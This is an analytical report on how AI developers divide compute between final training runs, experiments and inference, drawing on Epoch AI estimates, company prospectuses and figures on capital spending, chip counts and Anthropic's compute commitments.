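The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast* reports that when Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model, reached its first million models, its co-founder Clément Delangue listed some famous ones and added "999,984 others". The site had 2.96 million public model repositories in its analysis of January to August 2026, according to news.baeke.info's summary, *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026). The total has since passed 3 million, but it includes duplicates, small experiments and fine-tuned versions, which are existing models that someone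 has trained a little further, according to 0dev's repost, *Hugging Face Surpasses 3 Million Models on Its Hub*.

These millions of models probably account for little compute. Nobody records how much each one took to train, but if the average was ten hours on a single H100, three million models would have used 30 million chip-hours. At 35 percent utilisation, that would be about as much compute as the final training run of Llama 3. Grok 4 used about 13 times as much.

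Many of the small models also get most of their ability from someone else's large training run, because fine-tuning starts from parameters that another developer has already paid to train. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the most common starting point in Hugging Face's analysis. In an earlier report, Hugging Face (2026) found that large organisations, mainly American and Chinese, had developed the most popular models on the site.

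Small models are not necessarily experiments or hobby projects, however. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads on Hugging Face, although downloads are a weak measure of use because an automated system may fetch the same model thousands of times. Delangue takes the variety of models on the site as a sign that specialised models often beat a single all-purpose one.

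Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP had 33 entries in mid-2025, and Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models met the threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Twelve companies trained the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of them. Only 25 of the models have a numerical estimate of training compute. Grok 3 accounts for 37 percent of those models' combined compute, and Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 together account for about half. These two are the only models listed above 10²⁶ FLOP, though GPT-4.5 would also exceed that level on the estimate based on hardware.

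More models have certainly passed 10²⁶ FLOP by now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. These figures are extrapolations from trends in investment and model releases, and they are hard to check without estimates for 2026 models.

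Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, shows the same concentration by another measure. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) attributes more than 90 percent of notable models to industry. The definition of "notable" favors industry somewhat, because universities can compete on citations but rarely on users or cost. Epoch AI, whose research the index cites, counts a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, gathered many citations, has historical importance, had over a million monthly users, or cost over a million dollars to develop.

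Academic researchers have far less compute than companies. The final tests that Gundlach and colleagues ran at MIT took 576 chip-hours, which a cluster of 100,000 chips would complete in 21 seconds. Even a university group with exclusive use of 100 H100s, running all year at 35 percent utilisation, would need about nine years to train one model of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than 450 years to match Grok 4. Academics can get more compute by working with companies, as Fudan University's researchers did on *Predictable Scale*. These individual cases do not show how much compute a typical university has, and neither does a database of models, since it records the runs that researchers carried out and not the chips they had available.

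### Unreported models, experiments and inference

Epoch AI's database has 70 notable base models from 2023, but only 44 of them have a compute estimate. Disclosure has since become worse. The United Nations University points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for some of their most compute-intensive models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, while independent estimates of training compute have kept rising. The database also omits models that companies never reveal, although Epoch AI thinks the very largest ones usually become public.

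The boundary of a training run is also becoming less clear. A developer may use a large model to write synthetic data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. The projection of model counts treats DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 as one model, because DeepSeek built R1 by post-training V3. Grouping models this way made sense when post-training took 1 percent of the compute, but a database that ignores post-training today could miss a large part of the total compute.

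The databases include almost no experiments. *Predictable Scale* alone trained 3,700 models to tune two settings, about as many as Epoch AI has catalogued since 1950. A large developer can run many such sweeps without publishing any. The growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 therefore shows that final runs have become enormous, but it cannot show that they take most of a developer's compute.

A model's entry also doesn't change with use. GPT-4's figure would be 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP however many questions it had answered. To measure this work, analysts have to start from a company's chips or its bills. Epoch AI had already done this for OpenAI's spending before it launched estimates for five leading developers in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that these estimates cover the compute the companies use for research, training and inference.

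## How AI developers divide their compute

A developer's spending on chips covers tests and unreleased models as well as the models listed in a database. Most developers keep this spending private, so Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from reports in The Information and The New York Times. The reports drew on documents that OpenAI had shared with investors in September 2024, and the figures for the last quarter were projections.

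OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research. The company was spreading its research costs over "multiple years", so the $1 billion covered only one year's portion. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, which doubles the research figure to $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes research from training, so Epoch AI combined them as development. Development then comes to about $5 billion, or 74 percent of the total including inference. This share changes little with the assumed schedule, from 69 percent with no adjustment to 77 percent with a three-year schedule.

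Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs for all the models released between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025 cost roughly $480 million. GPT-4.5 accounts for about $390 million of this, based on the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the training compute in FLOP and converted it into money. Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The range for Sora Turbo, which generates video, runs from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the range for the reasoning models runs from 1 to 30 percent of the compute of their base models.

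By these figures, final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's development compute and about 7 percent of all its compute. At the top of every range, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, or 24 percent of development compute. Final runs would make up half of development compute only if nearly every estimate were at the top of its range.

The $1.8 billion for inference presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch AI thinks this spending was significant but perhaps less than OpenAI's own inference bill. Even if the two were equal, development would still have taken 58 percent of the combined total. It is debatable whether Microsoft's chips should be counted. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI used to receive only 20 percent of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's servers, and since April 2026 it has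 received none.

### MiniMax, Z.ai and the price of a training run

OpenAI may have been an exception in 2024. In January 2026, two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and disclosed how much they had spent on development compute. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the two companies' final training runs.

| Company | Spending period | Development compute | Share of final runs |
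|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Developers pay for training some months before they release a model, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later. For Z.ai, these were the models released from October 2024 to September 2025. The choice of lag matters because Z.ai's spending rose fast. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI puts Z.ai's development compute at $183 million in the first half of 2025, which leaves $33 million for the six months before. If Z.ai paid for its models earlier than Denain and Wu assume, the matching spending is smaller and final training runs make up a larger share of it.

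Denain and Wu use a formula to convert the number of operations in each final run into a dollar cost. For example, a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour at 25 percent utilisation. A run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on these chips therefore takes about 3.4 million chip-hours, which costs $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Neither the utilisation nor the price is known precisely. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15 to 35 percent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00, so the same run could cost between $3.6 million and $16.9 million.

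Reinforcement learning makes the conversion harder, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently. If a tenth of the operations in the example were reinforcement learning at 5 percent utilisation, the cost would rise to $9.4 million, with more than a third of it coming from reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu give two ranges for this utilisation, 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. The example run would cost $6.9 million at 20 percent and $22.9 million at 1 percent. They presumably used the lower range, because the appendix describes the actual simulation.

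Denain and Wu handled the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. They drew values at random from the ranges, calculated the result and repeated this 50,000 times. In each draw, all of a company's models shared one chip price and one utilisation figure for ordinary training because, they reason, these depend mostly on the market and the period rather than on the individual model. An error in the chip price therefore raises or lowers the cost of all the company's models together instead of averaging out.

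The least certain item is Hailuo 02, a video model from MiniMax. MiniMax has not published enough detail to calculate its training compute, and Denain and Wu's 90 percent interval for its cost runs from $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They consider this plausible because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's development compute falls from 22.6 percent to about 12 percent, with an interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. The 12 percent figure is too low because the development total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo. If Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, final runs would make up close to half of MiniMax's development compute.

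It is also unclear what period the MiniMax figure covers. Epoch AI's separate breakdown gives MiniMax $142 million of development compute in the first nine months of 2025, nearly the same as Denain and Wu's $141 million for twelve months. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024. If the $141 million covers only nine months, and MiniMax spent at the same rate in the missing quarter, the share spent on final runs drops to about 17 percent.

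Z.ai's disclosed compute spending is probably incomplete because it covers fees for rented computing but not the cost of the company's own hardware. The true share of final runs may therefore be a little lower than 12.3 percent.

All three percentages are shares of money, and final runs use chips more efficiently than experiments do. For final runs to account for half of development operations, their utilisation would have to be more than nine times that of other development work at OpenAI, about seven times at Z.ai and 3.4 times at MiniMax. If final runs had four times the utilisation, as in the invented example of ten firms, they would have taken 54 percent of MiniMax's development operations. The claim that most compute goes to final runs is therefore wrong for all three companies when compute is measured in money, but it could be right for MiniMax when compute is measured in operations.

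### Do followers need fewer experiments?

MiniMax's higher share fits what Denain and Wu call catch-up growth. A company at the frontier has many plausible directions to explore and does not know which will work at scale. Followers can read the leader's papers, pick up rumours, study how its models behave or train on text that those models generate. Even knowing that something is possible tells them where to look. They should therefore need fewer experiments and be able to put a larger share of their development compute into final runs.

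OpenAI spent about $5 billion to produce models whose final training runs cost around half a billion. If these figures are right, a competitor that could skip all the exploratory development could in principle have made similar models for a tenth of the price.

There is some evidence that MiniMax took this route. Anthropic has accused it of running a campaign to extract answers from Claude to train its models, involving more than 13 million exchanges, a higher number than for DeepSeek or the Chinese developer Moonshot. Z.ai fits the hypothesis badly, because it was also behind the frontier but its share was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. One of its later models, GLM-5, often identifies itself as Claude, which might mean that Z.ai trained it on Claude's answers. Denain and Wu consider this weak evidence, because text written by Claude is also common on the web.

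Three companies are too few to settle whether the hypothesis is right, especially as all the support for it comes from MiniMax, and most of MiniMax's lead disappears without Hailuo. The companies also differ in ways other than their distance from the frontier. MiniMax earned much of its revenue from video. OpenAI's figures come from 2024, while the Chinese companies spent most of their money in 2025, when reasoning models had already changed how developers train. A better test would follow several companies over several years and check whether the share spent on final runs falls as a company approaches the frontier.

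Whatever MiniMax and Z.ai learned from the leading developers, they still spent most of their development compute on exploration and other work besides final training runs. The share was 77 percent at MiniMax and 88 percent at Z.ai.

### Anthropic's prospectus and OpenAI's audited accounts

Denain and Wu hoped that more stock market listings would bring better data. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, a preliminary prospectus. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

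The filing also gives Anthropic's cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. It was $2.38 billion, equal to 27 percent of the compute bill. The share of compute spending that goes to serving these customers may be lower, since cost of revenue can include other expenses. Anthropic does not say how it divides the remaining $6.57 billion. It describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that the company allocates capacity where it is most productive.

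The widely quoted figure of 66 percent for research and development comes from a calculation by the news site Tom's Hardware. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, then subtracted this and the cost of revenue from the total, which left at least $5.93 billion for "training, research and internal use". The estimate is reasonable, but internal use can include work that is neither training nor research, such as an accountant at Anthropic using Claude to check an invoice.

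The estimate also doesn't separate out spending on final training runs. To account for more than half of the $5.93 billion, those runs would have needed more than about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 35 percent utilisation on the chips in Denain and Wu's formula. That equals the top of the rough range for GPT-6 Astra. The threshold would be higher with newer chips, which do more work per dollar. A company that releases several models in six months could conceivably reach it, but Anthropic has not published the training compute of its models.

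The cost of revenue fell from 44 percent of Anthropic's compute spending a year earlier to 27 percent, while revenue grew fourteenfold. Of the extra $6.6 billion spent on compute, about $1.4 billion went to the cost of revenue and at least $4.7 billion to training, research and internal use. More efficient serving and a shortage of chips each explain part of the falling share. Anthropic says customers wanted more compute than it had available, so the low share doesn't indicate weak demand, and with more chips the company would probably have spent more on serving.

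Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on development and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. It called the estimate somewhat speculative, but the figures agree well with the prospectus. *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the private research firm Sacra, gives a total of $4.38 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate therefore implies about $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, between the $2.05 billion of the third quarter and the roughly $3.4 billion of the first quarter of 2026.

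OpenAI's 2025 figures come from audited accounts that the company has not published. The technology writer Zitron (2026) reported them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, using documents that he had seen and that, he writes, the Financial Times independently verified. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) relays the newspaper's own account, which also gives total spending of $34 billion and puts research and development at about $19 billion.

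That $19 billion includes salaries and other costs, so it is not a measure of development compute alone. A closer measure is OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main compute supplier, which totaled $17.2 billion. OpenAI booked $10.59 billion of this as research and development and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue. Zitron thinks the research and development amount is most likely the cost of training models, though that category would also include experiments. If the cost of revenue includes Microsoft's contractual share of OpenAI's sales, less than $6.05 billion of the payments went to serving models. The payments also exclude any spending with other suppliers.

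OpenAI's audited figures for 2024 are compatible with Epoch AI's estimates. The company spent $7.81 billion on research and development that year, which could include the estimated $5 billion of compute. Its cost of revenue was $2.65 billion, which could include the estimated $1.8 billion of inference.

| Company and period | Development | Serving | Development share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
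| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Press reports of investor documents |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 64% | Payments to Microsoft only |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least $1.2 billion | At most $1.1 billion | At least 51% | Prospectus and estimate of free access |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $3.0 billion | At least 66% | Prospectus and estimate of free access |
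| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Prospectus |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Prospectus |

Development took a larger share of compute than serving in every row of the table, although only narrowly at Anthropic in the first half of 2025. The claim that serving has overtaken development is therefore wrong for these companies and periods. Serving's share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic, so the table shows no common trend. Development's share was 95 percent at Z.ai mostly because the company had few customers, with only $27 million of revenue in six months.

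Epoch AI's page *Leading AI companies* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than in the first half of that year. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI, nearly three times what it paid Microsoft in 2025.

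Some of Anthropic's latest spending increase reflects higher prices. About half of its third-quarter bill, $5.0 billion, was for compute under short-term contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. If short-term compute cost 1.5 times as much per chip-hour, that half of the bill would have bought only about 40 percent of the chip-hours. Spending in such a quarter is therefore a poor measure of how many more chips a company is using.

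### What experiment compute contains

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarised the estimate for OpenAI under the heading "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments". It also suggested that most of the costs of AI now come from experiments rather than from training and deploying models.

However, Epoch AI did not measure spending on experiments. Subtracting its estimate for final runs from total development compute leaves about $4.5 billion, or two thirds of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. This remainder covers synthetic data and unreleased models as well as tests. A model released six months later would count as a final run in the next year's figures. Because the remainder is an amount of spending, it also includes rented chips that sat idle or ran jobs that failed.

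Tests account for more than half of OpenAI's compute spending only if they took at least three quarters of that $4.5 billion. They may well have, but the heading is wrong if synthetic data, unreleased models and idle chips together used more than a quarter. The estimate also covers only OpenAI, not the costs of AI in general.

Not all tests are new research. StepFun and its partners, for example, trained 3,700 models to search for the best learning rate, which is much closer to calibrating a machine than to looking for a new idea. A complete record of OpenAI's tests would not show how much of its work was original unless it also included the purpose of each test.

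The amount spent suggests that most compute goes to industrial-scale work. At $2 per chip-hour, $4.5 billion pays for about 260,000 chips running continuously for a year. If a thousand researchers had shared them equally, each would have had about 260, which is hard to reconcile with small one-off trials on a single chip. The evidence is indirect, since the total does not show how large individual jobs were or whether they were planned as part of a larger programme.

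### Inference that serves no customer

Developers already ran models for their own purposes, such as writing synthetic data. Coding agents are now adding to this internal inference.

According to figures OpenAI has published on its own researchers, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. In total, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every working day of the human staff. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than the humans.

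Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The figure does not measure how much compute this took, and people may still have had to plan and check Claude's contributions.

AI developers use inference for development as well as for serving customers. When a coding agent at OpenAI prepares a training experiment, its chips do the same work as when a software company pays to use the agent. A count of chips running inference would put both uses in the same category, while an accountant would record the first as development and the second as serving. Development spending also includes more than training. Anthropic's prospectus lists $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, and nobody outside the company knows how much of that is inference.

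Serving, including to free users, took at most a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Inference used in development could make inference's share of the total much larger. If serving took the full third and a quarter of development spending went to inference, then inference took half of the total. If half of development spending went to inference, the share was two thirds. In both cases, the company would have spent about twice as much on development as on serving.

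Coding agents were probably still a small part of OpenAI's bill in August. The published percentiles imply an average of at least $940 per researcher per day. For an illustrative group of 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year, this comes to $235 million, less than half a percent of the $50 billion planned for 2026. The real cost to OpenAI is presumably lower, because the prices it charges include a margin. But the average could be far higher than $940, because the percentiles give no upper limit for the heaviest users.

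This could change quickly. According to a one-sentence summary on Epoch AI's page from October 2026, the value of researchers' agent use at OpenAI had recently been doubling roughly every month. At that rate, it would rise from $235 million a year to $3.8 billion a year in four months and $15 billion in six. Such growth cannot last long at a company with a limited number of chips, and a few months of data are weak evidence for any forecast.

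### Inference across the whole industry

The consultancy Deloitte has projected that inference will take about two thirds of AI compute in 2026, whereas in Anthropic's accounts at least two thirds went to training, research and internal use. Both figures may be right because they measure different things.

Deloitte's projection covers the whole industry, and frontier developers probably use less than half of all AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A bank that runs a chatbot or a shop that recommends products uses chips mainly for inference, often with models that somebody else trained. The industry can therefore use most of its compute for inference even if frontier developers do not. Suppose, hypothetically, that frontier developers use 40 percent of all AI compute and devote 30 percent of their share to inference, while everyone else devotes 90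 percent to inference. Inference would then account for 66 percent of the industry's compute.

An industry-wide figure for inference may also include developers' internal use, much of which they would record as research and development. The calculation for Anthropic shows that a company could match Deloitte's two-thirds figure for inference while spending most of its money on development.

The shares may also be measured in different units. The accounts record money, and a dollar buys fewer chip-hours under an expensive short-term contract than under a long one. An industry-wide share might instead refer to chips, electricity or operations. Inference generally achieves lower utilisation than training, so its share of operations should be smaller than its share of chip-hours.

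A projection for the whole industry is weaker evidence than a company's accounts, because no one records what each of the world's AI chips is doing. It also does not show who the inference is for. If the two-thirds figure is right, serving may well have overtaken development across the industry as a whole, but not at the frontier developers whose spending is known.

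## Capital spending and chips: how much is built and who uses it

AI developers rent much of their compute from larger technology companies, whose spending is easier to follow because they report it every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald, an analyst who tracks the four companies' results, gives this total in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

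The quarter's spending also equalled 84 percent of what the four spent in all of 2024, which puts that year's total at about $250 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that spending by the largest cloud companies grew about 70 percent in 2025. At that rate, the four spent roughly $425 billion in 2025. They spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and their full-year forecasts total $720–740 billion.

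| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About +30% | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | +84% | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's growth rate is implied by the total and the other three companies' figures. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports the same quarterly figures for Alphabet and Microsoft and the same forecasts for Amazon and Microsoft.

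Amazon's 2026 forecast of $220 billion does not fit its quarterly figures. The forecast covers only cash spending, while Fitzgerald also counts finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Subtracting the other three companies' spending from the nine-month total leaves at least $177 billion for Amazon, so it could spend at most $43 billion in the fourth quarter without exceeding its forecast. That would be little more than half of what it spent in the third quarter, yet Amazon plans to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. If Amazon instead repeats its third-quarter spending, the four companies will spend more than $750 billion in 2026.

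Not all of this money is for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65 percent, of the company's spending in the third quarter. The rest went to its other businesses, including shops and a delivery network. Even the cloud division runs many ordinary websites and databases. Alphabet says the "vast majority" of its spending supports AI, but only about 65 percent of its technical investment went to servers and networking equipment, while the other 35 percent paid for data centres.

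In other ways the total is too low. Meta owns 20 percent of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will start leasing them in 2028 and 2029. Most of their cost will therefore never appear in Meta's capital spending. The total also leaves out spending by every other builder, including Oracle, SpaceX and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output.

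### From dollars to chips

The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw. Epoch AI assumes that each of Nvidia's GB200 chips needs 2,090 watts, including servers and other equipment, so one gigawatt of power for computing equipment can run about 480,000 of them. Each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, so those chips are equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s.

If each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network, the equipment costs $24 billion. If the building, power supply and cooling take 35 percent of the total, as at Alphabet, the whole site costs about $37 billion. At $40,000 per chip, the site would cost about $29 billion, and at $60,000, about $44 billion. The chip prices are assumptions, and Alphabet's split describes one quarter's spending on a mixture of Google's own chips and Nvidia's.

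World totals give a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so manufacturers sold about 13 million that year. Those chips need roughly 11 to 13 gigawatts, depending on how many are the newest kind. Dividing $425 billion by that power gives $33–39 billion per gigawatt. The close match is partly luck, because the $425 billion includes non-AI spending and leaves out what other companies spent.

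New capacity grows faster than spending because chips keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 30 to 49 percent more computing each year. If spending grows 70 percent in 2026, the world would add 2.2 to 2.5 times as much capacity as it did in 2025 and have about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

Most of them come from Nvidia, which had sold more than 13 million of the 20 million by the end of 2025. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, up 110 percent from a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of this, up 71 percent. Sales to smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses almost tripled, to $47.5 billion. Spending by the four big companies therefore makes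 up a shrinking share of the build-out.

A chip does no computing until someone installs it and connects it to power. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that this took about three months, although it later cut the time to weeks. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips enter use one quarter after sale, or 12 million if they take two quarters. *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Amazon had more new servers than its data centres had electricity for. The $5 billion is only about 6 percent of what Amazon spent in the third quarter.

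None of these figures separates training from serving, because the same chips can do both. But they do show planned, budgeted work on enormous fleets of chips, which is enough to support the claim about industrial scale.

### Who uses the chips

Chip ownership is a poor guide to who uses the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use, and Google and Meta own millions that their AI laboratories don't use. Epoch AI has tried to estimate use directly for five frontier developers.

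Epoch AI has its best evidence for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix, after a delay for installation. On that assumption, OpenAI had about three older Hopper chips for every two Blackwells, the generation that includes the GB200, by the end of 2025. That mix provides about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or about 1.8 million for 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes older chips and allows for errors in the power figures, gives a median of 1.74 million.

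As a check, Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by chip rental prices. The result, 1.64 million, is close to the estimate based on power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

The other developers' computing capacity is harder to estimate. Anthropic's figure relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI has to guess how much of each parent company's computing capacity goes to frontier AI.

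| Developer | Median, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI's median estimates for these five, published in September 2026, add up to 6.1 million chips, or 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably running. If installation took two quarters instead of one, about 12 million were running and the share rises to 51 percent. The finding that these five used less than half therefore depends on chips entering service fairly quickly. However, a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for some of the five, and Epoch AI calls its figures tentative.

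Google and Meta use much of the remainder. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Gemini, Google's family of AI models, for business customers. Both companies also run recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that these systems used about half of Meta's AI compute. They are large models that serve huge numbers of people every day, although they get far less attention than chatbots.

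About 7 million H100-equivalents remain after subtracting the compute used by the five developers and roughly 3 million for the rest of Google and Meta. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown, but says likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run freely available models, and groups working on images, sound, biology and robotics. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own servers, using up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI itself. Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba have rented capacity in Southeast Asia.

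The frontier developers' share is probably growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

### Commitments for the next decade

Unlike capital spending, a forward commitment is a promise to pay later, and how strong it is as evidence depends on how easily the buyer can get out of it. Some contracts set a minimum payment whether or not the buyer uses the chips. Others set only a maximum, or take effect only if the supplier finishes a building.

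Estimates of how much Anthropic has promised to spend vary. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report from September, is based on a confidential version of the prospectus and covers six suppliers. Tom's Hardware used the public version from late October, which included more and larger deals, and estimated the total at $782–807 billion.

| Supplier | Reuters, September | Tom's Hardware, October | Can Anthropic cancel? |
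|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| Google | $111.1 billion | $114.5 billion | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract, or for capacity it fails to deliver |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, with 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
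| AMD | About $20 billion | About $20 billion | Only if AMD breaks the contract; no fixed sum |
| Nscale | – | Up to $44.6 billion | In limited cases; pays only for delivered capacity |
| Lambda | – | $41.3 billion | Partly |
| Further Google-designed chips | – | $125–150 billion | Not stated |
| Total | $518 billion | $782–807 billion | |

Bigger deals with SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Google account for $53 billion of the increase, and the new contracts with Nscale and Lambda add another $86 billion. That brings the total to $657 billion. The last $125–150 billion is an estimate for chips that suppliers would deliver between 2028 and 2031.

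Anthropic's firmest contracts are with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They came to $414 billion in Reuters' count, which matches its finding that Anthropic must pay about 80 percent of the total whether or not it uses the capacity. In the later count, they come to $431 billion, only 4 percent more and little more than half of the new total. Most of the difference between the two totals therefore comes from contracts that Anthropic can cancel, that depend on delivery, or whose size is estimated.

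Other estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments differ in which deals they include. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* cites a range of $542–567 billion from Fortune. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) gives a total of more than $750 billion, including deals still under negotiation. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out its own total in the public prospectus.

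At the end of September, Google's parent, Alphabet, had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, for inventory and energy as well as computing equipment. It had another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet started. Some of this presumably pays for capacity that Google will sell to Anthropic, so adding the two companies' commitments together would count the same chips twice. Nvidia has committed to pay its suppliers $390 billion for parts and manufacturing, up from $119 billion six months earlier.

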